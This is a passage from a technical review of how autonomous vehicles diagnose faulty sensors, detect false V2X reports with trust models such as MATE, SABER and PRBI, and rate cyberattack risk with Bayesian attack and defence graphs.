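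This is good evidence that continuing to use the accurate sensors matters more than making clever predictions without them. It is weaker evidence about cars, because each simulation lasted only ten seconds, the false readings were fixed offsets, and the pole stood alone. A probing movement that is harmless on a test bench could also surprise a driver behind the car.

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, applied a similar idea to a simulated spacecraft with a single camera, which had to tell apart a damaged lens, a rapidly changing view and a view with too little detail. Every method they tried found the cause of severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose the spacecraft's movements to reveal the fault succeeded with mild ones. They assumed that only one fault occurs at a time.

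### Which part of the perception system is wrong?

In a car, the output in doubt is often a list of detected objects. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) studied how to identify the faulty part when the camera, LiDAR and radar software report different obstacles. They monitored Baidu Apollo in a driving simulator in ten situations, including a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys.

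Antonante and colleagues' monitor compares the obstacle lists from the camera, the LiDAR, the radar and the fusion software in pairs. It tests each pair for a missing or extra obstacle, a position that differs by more than 2.5 metres, and a different label, which makes 18 tests across the six pairs. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which list is at fault, so the monitor has to infer that from the pattern of all 18 results. The researchers compare three ways to do this.

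The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. If the camera disagrees with both the LiDAR and the radar, a camera fault alone explains both failures. If it disagrees only with the LiDAR, a fault in either sensor is an equally small explanation. The method ignores tests that pass, since two faulty lists can agree.

The probabilistic method uses a factor graph in which some functions give the prior probability of each fault, and others give the probability of each test result under each combination of faults. The method then looks for the most probable combination of faults.

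In a made-up example, the camera misses an obstacle 5% of the time, the LiDAR 2% and the radar 1%. A test comparing two sensors fails 90% of the time if either is wrong and 2% of the time if both are right. If the camera fails its tests against both other sensors and those two agree, the probability that only the camera is wrong is about 99%. If only the test between the camera and the LiDAR fails, there is a 75% probability that all three sensors are right and the test gave a false alarm.

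The third method trains a graph neural network, which passes information between linked faults and tests, on examples with known faults. Antonante and colleagues tried four designs, and the table shows GraphSAGE, which had the best overall accuracy. The table also includes two simple rules. One marks everything involved in a failed test as faulty, and the other marks whichever source comes lower in a fixed ranking of reliability.

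| Method | Identification, all faults | Identification, faults in the obstacle lists | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 92.8% | 96.5% | 76.7% |
| Fixed ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

All the figures show accuracy, the share of correct decisions. The factor graph was the most accurate at identification, but it got only 24 more decisions right than the fixed ranking, out of 2,640 (165 test moments with 16 possible faults each). The moments were 0.3 seconds apart within a drive, so many of them probably resemble one another and the training data.

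High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because most faults are absent most of the time. The factor graph found 67% of the actual faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

The factor graph did worse at detection, the simpler question of whether anything is wrong, because it can explain a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification. That seems sensible as long as the factor graph can't cancel the rule's alarm. The factor graph took less than a millisecond per decision, so a vehicle could easily run both.

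Another simulation shows the value and limits of comparing sensors. A deer crossed the road in front of the car, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor attributed the fault to the camera 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The LiDAR and the camera both missed it, so their lists of detected objects agreed, the tests passed, and the monitor briefly reported no fault.

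### When an adversary replaces the fault

The deer went unnoticed because two sensors happened to be wrong in the same way, and an attacker can try to cause this deliberately. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) describes the worst case that designers often assume. The attacker knows the vehicle's true state and how its software works, and can make the compromised sensors report any values, coordinated across sensors and over time. The designer knows how many sensors may be compromised but not which ones.

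Fault probabilities are much less useful against an attacker who chooses how the sensors fail. Researchers usually drop the probabilities and work out how many sensors can give false readings before it becomes impossible to identify which ones are under attack.

Suppose three sensors each determine the car's position, and two report 100 metres while one reports 108. If at most one is false, it must be the one reporting 108. If two could be false, the two that agree might be the false ones. With four sensors, two false ones could agree with each other and tie with the two correct ones. A theorem in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) therefore requires the number of sensors to be more than twice the number compromised, and the remaining sensors to be enough to determine the vehicle's state. A robotaxi's 13 cameras don't count as 13 sensors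 of its position if most of them face different directions.

The number of faults a model can identify also depends on how reliable its tests are. Antonante and colleagues calculated that their 18 tests could identify up to five simultaneous faults with certainty if every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong. That number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, as happened with the deer, and to zero if a test may pass despite any fault. A designer who expects a capable attacker has to plan for one of the last two cases.

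These limits describe what a designer can guarantee, but a method can do better against a particular attack. DeLorean usually identified four attacked sensor types out of five, and Andersson and Dán's system coped with two false sensors out of three in many runs. In both cases the attack started from a trustworthy state and added errors that the software could compare with its own recent history. Neither result shows what would happen if the false sensors gave consistent readings from the start.

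One way to find the sensors that are not under attack is to run a separate Kalman filter on each candidate group and look for a group whose readings are consistent with each other. The number of groups grows quickly, from 120 groups of seven when three of ten sensors are under attack to 38,760 groups of 14 when six of 20 are. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) take this approach in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, using logic-solving software to shorten the search.

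The set of sensors giving false readings may also change from one moment to the next. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) allows for this by using ranges of possible states instead of single estimates. If the ranges from a group of sensors share no possible state, at least one of those sensors is giving false readings. If they do share one, the sensors may all be working correctly, or an attacker may be keeping the errors small enough to avoid a conflict.

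A small error may do less harm, and a vehicle doesn't always have to identify its source. According to *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018), some systems need far fewer sensors to keep the estimation error within a fixed limit than to identify the false ones. This applies to systems in which many errors die out by themselves, but an error in a car's position stays until another measurement corrects it.

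## How can a vehicle judge whether to trust what others report?

A vehicle can check its sensors against one another, but a report from another vehicle often describes a place those sensors can't see. This makes the report useful but also hard to check.

### What vehicles share

A van may block the view of a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If a second car detects a motorcycle approaching behind the van and reports it over V2X radio, the first car can wait for it to pass. Researchers call this collaborative perception. Vehicles can share raw sensor data, features that a neural network has extracted from that data, or a list of detected objects. Lists use the least radio capacity, and the standards bodies SAE and ETSI have defined messages for them.

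An insider, meaning an attacker who controls a vehicle that takes part in this exchange, can add, remove or move objects in the shared data. The digital signature on each message doesn't prevent this, because the insider falsifies the data before the vehicle signs it with its valid key. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an association of car and telecoms companies, describes the belief that secure communication guarantees trust as a common misconception.

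In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) simulated insider attacks that made an object appear or disappear in the victim's view more than 86% of the time. In tests with three real vehicles running Baidu Apollo, the false data led to hard braking and a risk of collision.

One defence has each vehicle also share a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one is wrong. This check caught 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 3%, but it works only where at least one honest vehicle can see the area.

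### Checking a message against what is possible

Misbehaviour detection means finding V2X participants that send wrong data, whether because of an attack or a fault. The simplest checks apply to the messages in which each vehicle broadcasts its own position, speed and heading. CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021), a white paper from a group of carmakers, suppliers and research organizations, lists more than ten, including these:

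| Check | Example of a message that fails |
| --- | --- |
| Range | The sender's reported position is too far away for its radio to reach the receiver |
| Position | The position is inside a building |
| Position against speed | The sender moved 30 metres in a tenth of a second while reporting 20 metres a second |
| Overlap | Two vehicles report the same position at the same time |
| Sudden appearance | A vehicle first appears close by, with no earlier messages from further away |
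| Prediction | The position is far from where a Kalman filter expected it |

The basic version of each check returns pass or fail. A more tolerant version accounts for the measurement error the sender declares and returns a number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (no sign of a problem). Another program then combines the results. In simulation, some machine-learning programs did this slightly better than simple rules, but they took around 800 times as long, and the consortium favoured the rules.

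A vehicle that finds a problem with a message can report it to a central authority, which compares reports from many vehicles and can revoke the sender's certificate. This eventually removes an insider from the network, but it doesn't help the vehicle decide whether to brake now, because the vehicle sends its report when it next has a connection and doesn't wait for an answer. In 2021, the consortium also found too little field testing to judge how well the more advanced programs work.

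*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) concludes that no family of checks works everywhere. Checks that use only the receiver's own data are limited to what the receiver knows, and collaborative checks need other vehicles nearby. A report about a motorcycle behind a van usually calls for a collaborative check, so the receiver has to decide how much to rely on each of the other vehicles.

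### Opinions that include uncertainty

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. If a car has received one good report and one bad one from a neighbour, 50% seems a fair estimate of the chance that the next will be good. After 50 good and 50 bad reports, the estimate is still 50%, but it is much more reliable.

Subjective logic keeps the two cases apart by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for assessing trust in neural networks, gives the usual conversion from r pieces of evidence in favour and s against:

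belief = r / (W + r + s), disbelief = s / (W + r + s), uncertainty = W / (W + r + s)

W is a constant, commonly 2. With that value, the neighbour's two reports give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. After 100 reports the uncertainty is only 0.02. To turn an opinion back into a probability, the software multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which is another name for the prior, and adds the result to the belief. Here the base rate is 0.5.

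A car discounts an opinion from a source it only partly trusts. Under the rule in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), the car multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. For example, if the source's opinion that the road is clear is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the car's belief in the source is 0.7, the discounted opinion is (0.56, 0.07, 0.37). Low trust in a source therefore makes the car less sure of what the source reports, but doesn't make it believe the opposite.

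Van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic*, applied subjective logic to two checks on a vehicle's reported position (a VANET is a radio network of vehicles). The first was a range check. Because radio range varies with buildings and traffic, they made this check's opinion most uncertain near the edge of the expected range and more definite further from that edge. The second tested whether neighbours that should be able to hear the sender had listed it. When they combined the two opinions, the more certain one counted for more. In their simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, the combination produced slightly fewer false positives and slightly fewer missed attacks than the range check alone.

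The rule for combining opinions assumes that they are based on separate evidence. The European project CONNECT used subjective logic to build a trust framework for vehicles and tested it on detecting slow-moving traffic. CCAM, a European partnership on automated driving, reports that the test showed how easily a distributed system can count the same evidence twice.

How much a vehicle must trust a message depends on what the vehicle is about to do. A 5GAA white paper therefore distinguishes the message's actual trustworthiness from the level the decision requires. In its example, a car receives a warning that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and compares the two levels before braking automatically. The paper leaves open how to measure uncertainty across several sources.

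### How MATE estimates trust

MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, estimates trust in both vehicles and the objects they report. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) call each participant an agent, which can be a vehicle or a roadside unit. They model trust as the state in a hidden Markov model, so it can change over time and must be inferred from noisy evidence.

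The model stores each trust value as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 defined by two numbers, α and β. Evidence in favour increases α, and evidence against increases β. The mean is α / (α + β). The starting distribution, Beta(1,1), is flat, so every level of trust is equally plausible at first. Bayes' rule is easy to apply because updating the curve only requires adding to α or β.

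For each new set of sensor data, MATE does the following:

1. It matches the agents' reports to a common list of tracked objects.
2. It estimates what each agent should have seen, by tracing the paths of that agent's LiDAR pulses until something blocks them.
3. It turns each comparison into a piece of evidence, which Hallyburton and Pajic call a trust pseudomeasurement. An agent that reports an object provides evidence for it, and an agent that should have seen the object but didn't report it provides evidence against it.
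4. It updates trust in each object, weighting every piece of evidence by trust in the agent that provided it.
5. It updates trust in each agent according to how well its reports agree with the objects.
6. The fusion software gives less weight to agents with low trust.

The second step is essential. Without it, a car behind a wall would count as a witness against every object on the other side.

For example, one agent with trust of 0.9 and another with trust of 0.6 report an object that has no history. A third agent, with trust of 0.8, then has a clear view of the spot but doesn't report the object.

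| Evidence | α | β | Trust in the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First agent (0.9) reports it | 1.9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Second agent (0.6) reports it | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Third agent (0.8) should see it and doesn't | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| The same, if negative evidence counts threefold | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.42 |

If something had blocked the third agent's view, it would have added no evidence and trust would have stayed at 0.71.

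The last row shows the effect of giving negative evidence extra weight. A false object becomes easier to reject, since one honest agent with a clear view can outweigh two that report it. But an insider can also outweigh two honest agents that report a real pedestrian. The right weight therefore depends on whether the designer is more worried about false objects or missed real ones.

Trust in the agents then changes too. With a probability of 0.58, the object is only slightly more likely to exist than not, so this one disagreement slightly raises trust in the two agents that reported it and slightly lowers trust in the third.

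### How well MATE worked

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in scenarios with compromised agents. They report that it significantly reduced the error in the fused data and accurately detected the compromised agents.

An agent counts as compromised when trust in it falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more compromised agents but also flags more honest ones.

MATE assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. If the three agents in the example repeat the same reports for ten scans, with trust in each agent unchanged and negative evidence at normal weight, trust in the object rises from 0.58 to 0.64, and the uncertainty, calculated as in subjective logic, drops from 47% to 8%. But if the third agent misses the object because of a smear on its sensor, its tenth scan provides almost no information beyond the first.

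There is also no proof that the estimates converge on the right answer. Trust in objects depends on trust in agents, and vice versa, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. MATE also needs agents whose views overlap. If only one agent can see the motorcycle behind the van, no other agent can confirm or contradict its report.

A majority of agents that lie together can defeat the method. Suppose four agents start with trust of 0.5, three report the same false object, and the fourth sees an empty road. Trust in the object comes to 0.63. The honest agent then loses trust for disagreeing, so its reports count for less in the next scan. The same problem arises with a vehicle's own sensors, where identifying the false ones requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls.

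### One lie among many true reports

An insider may lie about a single object and report everything else correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* that MATE is weak against this because it pools all of an agent's reports into one trust value.

Suppose an agent reports 30 objects in each of ten scans, and one object in each scan is false. If each report counts as one piece of evidence, the agent has 290 in its favour and 10 against, which gives it a trust of 0.96. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the ratio of true to false reports stays the same.

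Their system, SABER, keeps MATE's pooled estimate and adds a separate Beta distribution for each suspicious pairing of an agent and an object. In the example, the ten lies about the false object would give that pair a trust of 1/12, or about 0.08. The agent's overall trust can't be higher than that of its worst pair, so its true reports can no longer offset the lies.

SABER uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test to decide which pairs to examine. If honest agents miss an object they should see in 5% of scans, and the designer wants to detect a miss rate of 50%, each miss adds 2.3 to the running total and each correct report subtracts 0.64. Correct reports therefore cancel out occasional misses, but repeated misses push the total over the threshold. SABER considers only objects near at least one of the agents, because honest errors are more common at long range. It also excludes the suspect's own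 reports when estimating whether an object exists.

Liu and colleagues compared SABER with MATE on simulated scenes with three to five agents, one of them compromised. Each attack lasted ten scans and affected a single object. The table gives the share of attackers and of honest agents that each system flagged at the end of the attack. The last two rows use the attack on shared features that Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed.

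| Attack | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest agents flagged, MATE | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest agents flagged, SABER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object missing from a shared list | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| False object in a shared list | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Object missing, shared features | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| False object, shared features | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

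MATE flags more of the agents that hide an object, but it also flags far more honest ones. When an attacker adds a false object to a shared list, MATE does little better than chance. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because its AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds, is 0.531, against 0.958 for SABER. Liu and colleagues explain that a new false object has no history to contradict it, and the attacker's own reports raise MATE's trust in it. When they made MATE penalize disagreement four times as heavily, it caught 36% of these attackers but flagged 32% of honest agents.

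This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SABER, so MATE may do better in a setup that suits it. Still, MATE's good results in its own tests evidently don't carry over to every kind of attack.

Detection depends heavily on leaving out the suspect's own reports. When they were included and the threshold stayed the same, SABER's detection rate for shared lists fell from 90% to 6% for missing objects and from 100% to zero for false ones. A different threshold recovers much of the loss but causes more false alarms.

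SABER was much better at catching false objects in shared lists after ten scans, which take about a second, than after seven. An attack that lasts only one or two scans may end before SABER reacts. If only one honest agent can see the spot where an attacker reports a false object, SABER may be unable to tell which of the two is lying.

### If the vehicle's own data may be false

MATE and SABER both rely on agreement between agents. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRBI, which instead compares the present with the recent past. It treats no vehicle as trustworthy, not even the one it runs on, because that vehicle's LiDAR may be under attack.

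PRBI uses the last set of detected objects that passed its checks as a reference. In normal driving, consecutive sets have a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while under attack it rarely exceeds 0.3. If the similarity drops, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data separately, and compares both results with the reference. A group that passes this comparison probably contains no attacker.

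The software can estimate the number of attackers from the share of checks that pass. If it assigns vehicles to groups at random, each additional attacker halves the chance that a group contains only honest vehicles. A pass rate of one in four therefore implies two attackers, and the two vehicles with the fewest passes are the likely attackers. The method needs an average of 2.5 checks per scan, however many vehicles take part. In tests, it restored the precision of object detection to between 79% and 87% of its level before the attack.

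Because PRBI doesn't count votes, a dishonest majority is less of a problem for it than for MATE, but it has to assume that the first scan is correct. It also seems poorly suited to catching the single lie that SABER looks for. If 20 objects stay the same and one false object appears, 20 of the 21 match, so the similarity is 0.95, which is higher than in ordinary driving.

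## How are Bayesian models used to rate risk before an attack?

The models described so far run on a vehicle in traffic and start from something it has observed, such as an alarm or an odd reading. Manufacturers also need to estimate risk before any attack happens, when there are no such observations, so that they can decide which defences to build in. They estimate how likely an attempted attack is to get past a given set of defences.

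### Points for time, skill and equipment

In ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, rating risk before an attack is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what needs protecting, rate the harm an attack could do (to safety, finances, operation or privacy), trace the paths an attacker could take, and rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. They combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk.

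The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, as Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, but its annex gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The table shows the annex's points for a hypothetical control-unit attack that needs specialized equipment (4 points) but no inside knowledge (0 points).

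| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Access | Total | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner, before anyone has published a method | 17 | 6 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Stranger, after publication | 4 | 3 | 10 | 21 | Low |
| Workshop employee, after publication | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Owner, after publication | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 | High |

The control unit is the same in all four rows. Breier and Hou rated four hardware attacks and found that one could likewise receive any of the four ratings, depending on who attacks and what others have already published.

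The second example in the annex rates attacks only by whether the attacker needs a network connection, a nearby position, local access or physical access. The third uses part of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. Holding a magnet against a compass would probably get that rating, however easy it was.

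Companies have noticed the inconsistency. Breier and Hou cite *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022), in which employees of a parts supplier found that analysts understand the access factor very differently. According to *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023), most car companies use their own version of the method, and keeping results consistent between companies is an open problem.

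The points system is older than the standard. EVITA, a European project that began in 2008 with BMW, Bosch and Continental among its partners, used much the same factors. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (2009), Ruddle, Ward and colleagues convert the total into a rank from 1 (hardest attack) to 5 (easiest). They call the rank an "attack probability" but use it only as a relative measure. They also assume someone will carry out every possible attack that offers any benefit, so they don't have to guess how often attacks happen.

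EVITA gives an attack the rank of its easiest step if the attacker can choose between several, and the rank of its hardest step if the attacker must complete them all. Because EVITA does not multiply ranks, adding a second required step that is no harder than the first leaves the rank unchanged.

### A defence graph for false GPS signals

A Bayesian attack graph gives each step of an attack a probability and links the steps with arrows. A defence graph does the same for the defences an attacker has to get past. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, Behfarnia and Eslami (2019) built a defence graph for GPS spoofing with six detection techniques, most of which combine two simpler checks. The timing technique, for example, uses the signal's arrival time and the consistency of the receiver's clock.

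A Bayesian model needs the probability that each simple check will detect a false signal. Behfarnia and Eslami rated the arrival-time check from 0 to 3 on each of four EVITA factors, giving it 2 for expertise, 1 for knowledge of the target, 3 for window of opportunity and 1 for equipment. The total was 7 out of 12, so they set the probability of detection at 7/12, or 0.58. The 0-to-3 scale and the division by 12 are their own additions to EVITA.

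The paper also calculates a second set of probabilities by dividing CVSS scores by 10. A high CVSS score normally means a more serious flaw, and the paper doesn't explain why it would also mean a high chance of detection.

The graph then needs tables that combine the simple checks. This is the one for the timing technique, with CVSS-based probabilities of 0.57 and 0.34:

| Arrival-time check | Clock check | Probability of this combination | Chance that a false signal gets past |
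| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects | Detects | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| Detects | Misses | 0.38 | 5% |
| Misses | Detects | 0.15 | 10% |
| Misses | Misses | 0.28 | 99.5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives a 32% chance that a false signal gets past the timing technique. The values in the last column come from four fixed levels with verbal labels, such as 0.995 for "almost sure" and 0.90 for "expected". Behfarnia and Eslami chose among these levels based on earlier papers.

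The next table shows the chance of success against growing sets of techniques. The last column allows for 10% errors, which might come from noise, faulty processing or hardware problems.

| Techniques in use | CVSS scores | EVITA scores | EVITA scores, 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| + timing | 3.6% | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| + signal processing | 0.98% | 0.71% | 3.3% |
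| + power monitoring | 0.22% | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| + satellite and inertial consistency | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.42% |
| + a sixth technique | 0.013% | 0.008% | 0.13% |

Behfarnia and Eslami conclude that a set of protection techniques can bring an attack's chance of success below 0.01%. That holds only with EVITA scores and no errors. With 10% errors, the chance against all six techniques is 0.13%, about 17 times higher.

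In the second row, with 10% errors, adding the timing technique raises the attacker's chance of success from 5.8% to 8.2%. This is strange, because adding a technique could never help an attacker who had to get past both. The model must therefore sometimes let a signal through even though one technique has caught it.

Suppose authentication misses 5% of false signals and timing misses 30%. Then 1.5% of false signals get past both techniques, and 32% get past exactly one. If the vehicle wrongly accepts a fifth of the signals that only one technique caught, the attack succeeds 1.5% + 6.4% = 7.9% of the time, compared with 5% for authentication alone. Something like this probably explains the result, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

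The very small figures also depend on how independently the techniques fail, as does the chance that a camera and a LiDAR both miss an obstacle. An attacker skilled enough to get past one technique is probably better than average at getting past the others. The graph has no node for the attacker's skill. Adding one would link the techniques and raise the estimated chance that all six fail.

### What does a probability made from a score mean?

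The 0.58 for the arrival-time check comes from an analyst's score for the attack's difficulty, 7 points out of 12. Nobody counted how many false signals the check caught, so the 0.58 can't be read like a 58% chance of rain, which should mean rain on about 58% of the days with that forecast.

The points are also ordinal, meaning they put levels in order but don't measure the distance between them. Level 2 is harder than level 1, but not necessarily twice as hard. ISO/SAE 21434's points for access rise unevenly (0, 1, 4, 10). If all four EVITA factors used those values instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the arrival-time check would get 16 points out of 40, and its probability of detection would be 0.40 instead of 0.58, even though the order of the levels would be the same.

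Shaffer and Voicu (2026), who work on ordinary computer security, state in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* that such arithmetic on ordinal inputs is not valid and that CVSS base scores are poor predictors of which flaws attackers exploit. The designers of CVSS didn't intend them to predict exploitation. According to *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the CVSS specification is clear that the base score doesn't reflect overall risk. Evaluators also score the same flaws inconsistently, according to *Ties at the Top* (2026).

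The usual defence of these figures is that they only need to rank the options. A manufacturer choosing between two sets of techniques has to know which is better, but doesn't need to know whether the chance of success is 0.01% or 0.1%. Behfarnia and Eslami suggest using the figures this way for vehicles with limits on energy, size and cost.

The defence is reasonable, but the paper's results give it little support. Each row of the table adds a technique to the row above, so almost any sensible model would put the rows in the same order. Comparing different sets of techniques of the same size would be a harder test, but the paper doesn't report one. With 10% errors, even the easy ordering fails at the second row. Among the simple checks, EVITA scores also rank a consistency check between satellites as the weakest, while CVSS scores rank the clock check as the weakest.

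### When the graph decides the answer

*Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (Sridar, 2025) uses a Bayesian attack graph to rate a car's infotainment system. Ten of the graph's nodes are starting threats, such as interference with data sent over Wi-Fi. Sridar gave each a probability using DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft described in 2002, by dividing scores of 1 to 3 by three and taking a weighted average. The ten probabilities range from 67% to 83%, and the graph gives a 93.5% chance that a safety-critical system is compromised.

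The lowest score is 1, so no threat can have a probability below 33%. Even if an analyst gave all ten threats the lowest score, Sridar's tables would produce a chance of about 78%. Most of the high result therefore comes from the scale and the tables rather than from the car itself.

The ranking also contains an error. Sridar measures a node's influence by setting it to "true" and calculating the new probability of compromise, but then subtracts the node's own probability instead of the original 93.5% probability of compromise. For control of the CAN bus, the paper reports an increase of 32.7 percentage points, but the actual increase is 3.6. CAN control ranks first either way, but correcting the error moves disruption of vehicle functions from 15th of 17 nodes to second.

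Other graphs lower the risk estimate. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applied one to a real attack on Ukraine's power grid and got a risk score of 3.9%. The paper explains that a long chain of steps lowers the final probability. For example, five steps with a 50% chance each give about 3%. A low score may therefore mean only that the analyst divided the attack into many steps.

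Sheehan, Murphy and colleagues (2018) avoided hand-written tables by training a network on the CVSS attributes of 104,210 known software flaws. Their paper, *Connected and autonomous vehicles*, reports nearly 100% accuracy on new cases and applies the network to a vehicle's GPS with and without cryptographic authentication. However, the network predicts the CVSS risk score, which a formula calculates from those same attributes, so its accuracy shows that it learned the formula and isn't evidence that it can predict attacks.

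*Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) rates each possible attack on an index from 0 (most secure) to 1, rather than with probabilities. The rating depends on how many defences cover the attack and what kind of intrusion detection the vehicle has. An attack with one defence and basic intrusion detection gets 0.4, regardless of how well the defence works. The paper calls the rating an index, which avoids implying that it was measured.

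Standards bodies also continue to use ratings. ISO/SAE 8475, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434, introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility rating that engineers expect once the defences are in place. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes the concept as informative only, and DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) still listed the document as a draft in July 2026.

### From a probability to a traffic jam

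*Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol, 2020) also estimates how an attack would affect traffic. One of its Bayesian networks describes a traffic signal that receives messages from vehicles. The arrows run from possible attacks, through the chance of detecting them, to roadside equipment and then to the signal controller, which has five states ranging from unaffected to critical.

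The inputs are ratings of low, medium or high, with maximum probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, mostly taken from earlier surveys and standards. Comert and colleagues drew values at random to see how much the results varied. On average, the controller had a 93% chance of being unaffected if it had a separate sensor to check the messages against, and a 73% chance if it didn't.

They then assigned each state a delay. An unaffected signal lets a vehicle through every 1.95 seconds, a slightly affected one every 2.6 seconds, and a critical one every 19.5 seconds. A traffic simulation gave these average increases:

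| Setting | Delay per vehicle | Average queue | Longest queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One junction, with sensor | 9.8 s (15%) | 2.5 vehicles (15%) | 4.2 vehicles (10%) |
| One junction, no sensor | 82 s (125%) | 21 vehicles (125%) | 29 vehicles (66%) |
| 25 junctions, with sensor | 5.0 s (4%) | 0.8 vehicles (3%) | 1.8 vehicles (3%) |
| 25 junctions, no sensor | 23 s (17%) | 3.6 vehicles (15%) | 7.1 vehicles (10%) |

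The state probabilities imply that the average time per vehicle rises by only about 3% with the sensor and 9% without it. The 9% increase more than doubles the delay at a single junction because the simulation includes traffic close to capacity, where queues grow quickly. The simulation may underestimate the effect in the larger network, since Comert and colleagues suspect that the one-hour run was too short for heavy traffic to clear the network.

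The second application is a platoon, a line of vehicles that exchange their speeds by radio so they can follow one another closely. In the Bayesian network for ten vehicles, the tenth vehicle's communication unit had a 94.2% probability of being unaffected, compared with 94.6% for a single vehicle. A separate simulation had four such platoons on 1.85 kilometres of highway, with errors in the speed each leader sent.

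Errors averaging 5 km/h increased the average delay by 57%, but only from 0.46 to 0.72 seconds. Errors averaging 40 km/h increased it to 8.3 seconds, 18 times the normal delay, and caused 13 stops. The paper's abstract gives these effects as 50% and "beyond 100%", which makes the first sound worse than it is and the second much milder.

The simulations are useful for showing how a disturbance spreads through traffic. The sensor's benefit is less certain, because Comert and colleagues derived it from probabilities they assigned to the network, not from a test of a real sensor.

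### Replacing scores with tests

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days, and its developers test the estimates against what happens. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. The score is low partly because exploitation is rare. If attackers exploited 2% of flaws, a forecast of 2% for every flaw would score 0.0196. The developers also found that attackers exploited flaws with higher estimates more often, roughly in line with the estimates. EPSS covers only published software flaws, so it can't rate the risk of a false satellite signal.

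Shaffer and Voicu's method for rating individual defences would suit a defence graph better. It describes a defence's effectiveness with a Beta distribution, which MATE also uses for trust, and updates it with test results. If engineers start with no knowledge of how well a spoofing check works, and it then catches 15 of 20 false signals, the estimate is 16/22, or 73%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Unlike 7 out of 12, this estimate gets more precise as tests accumulate.

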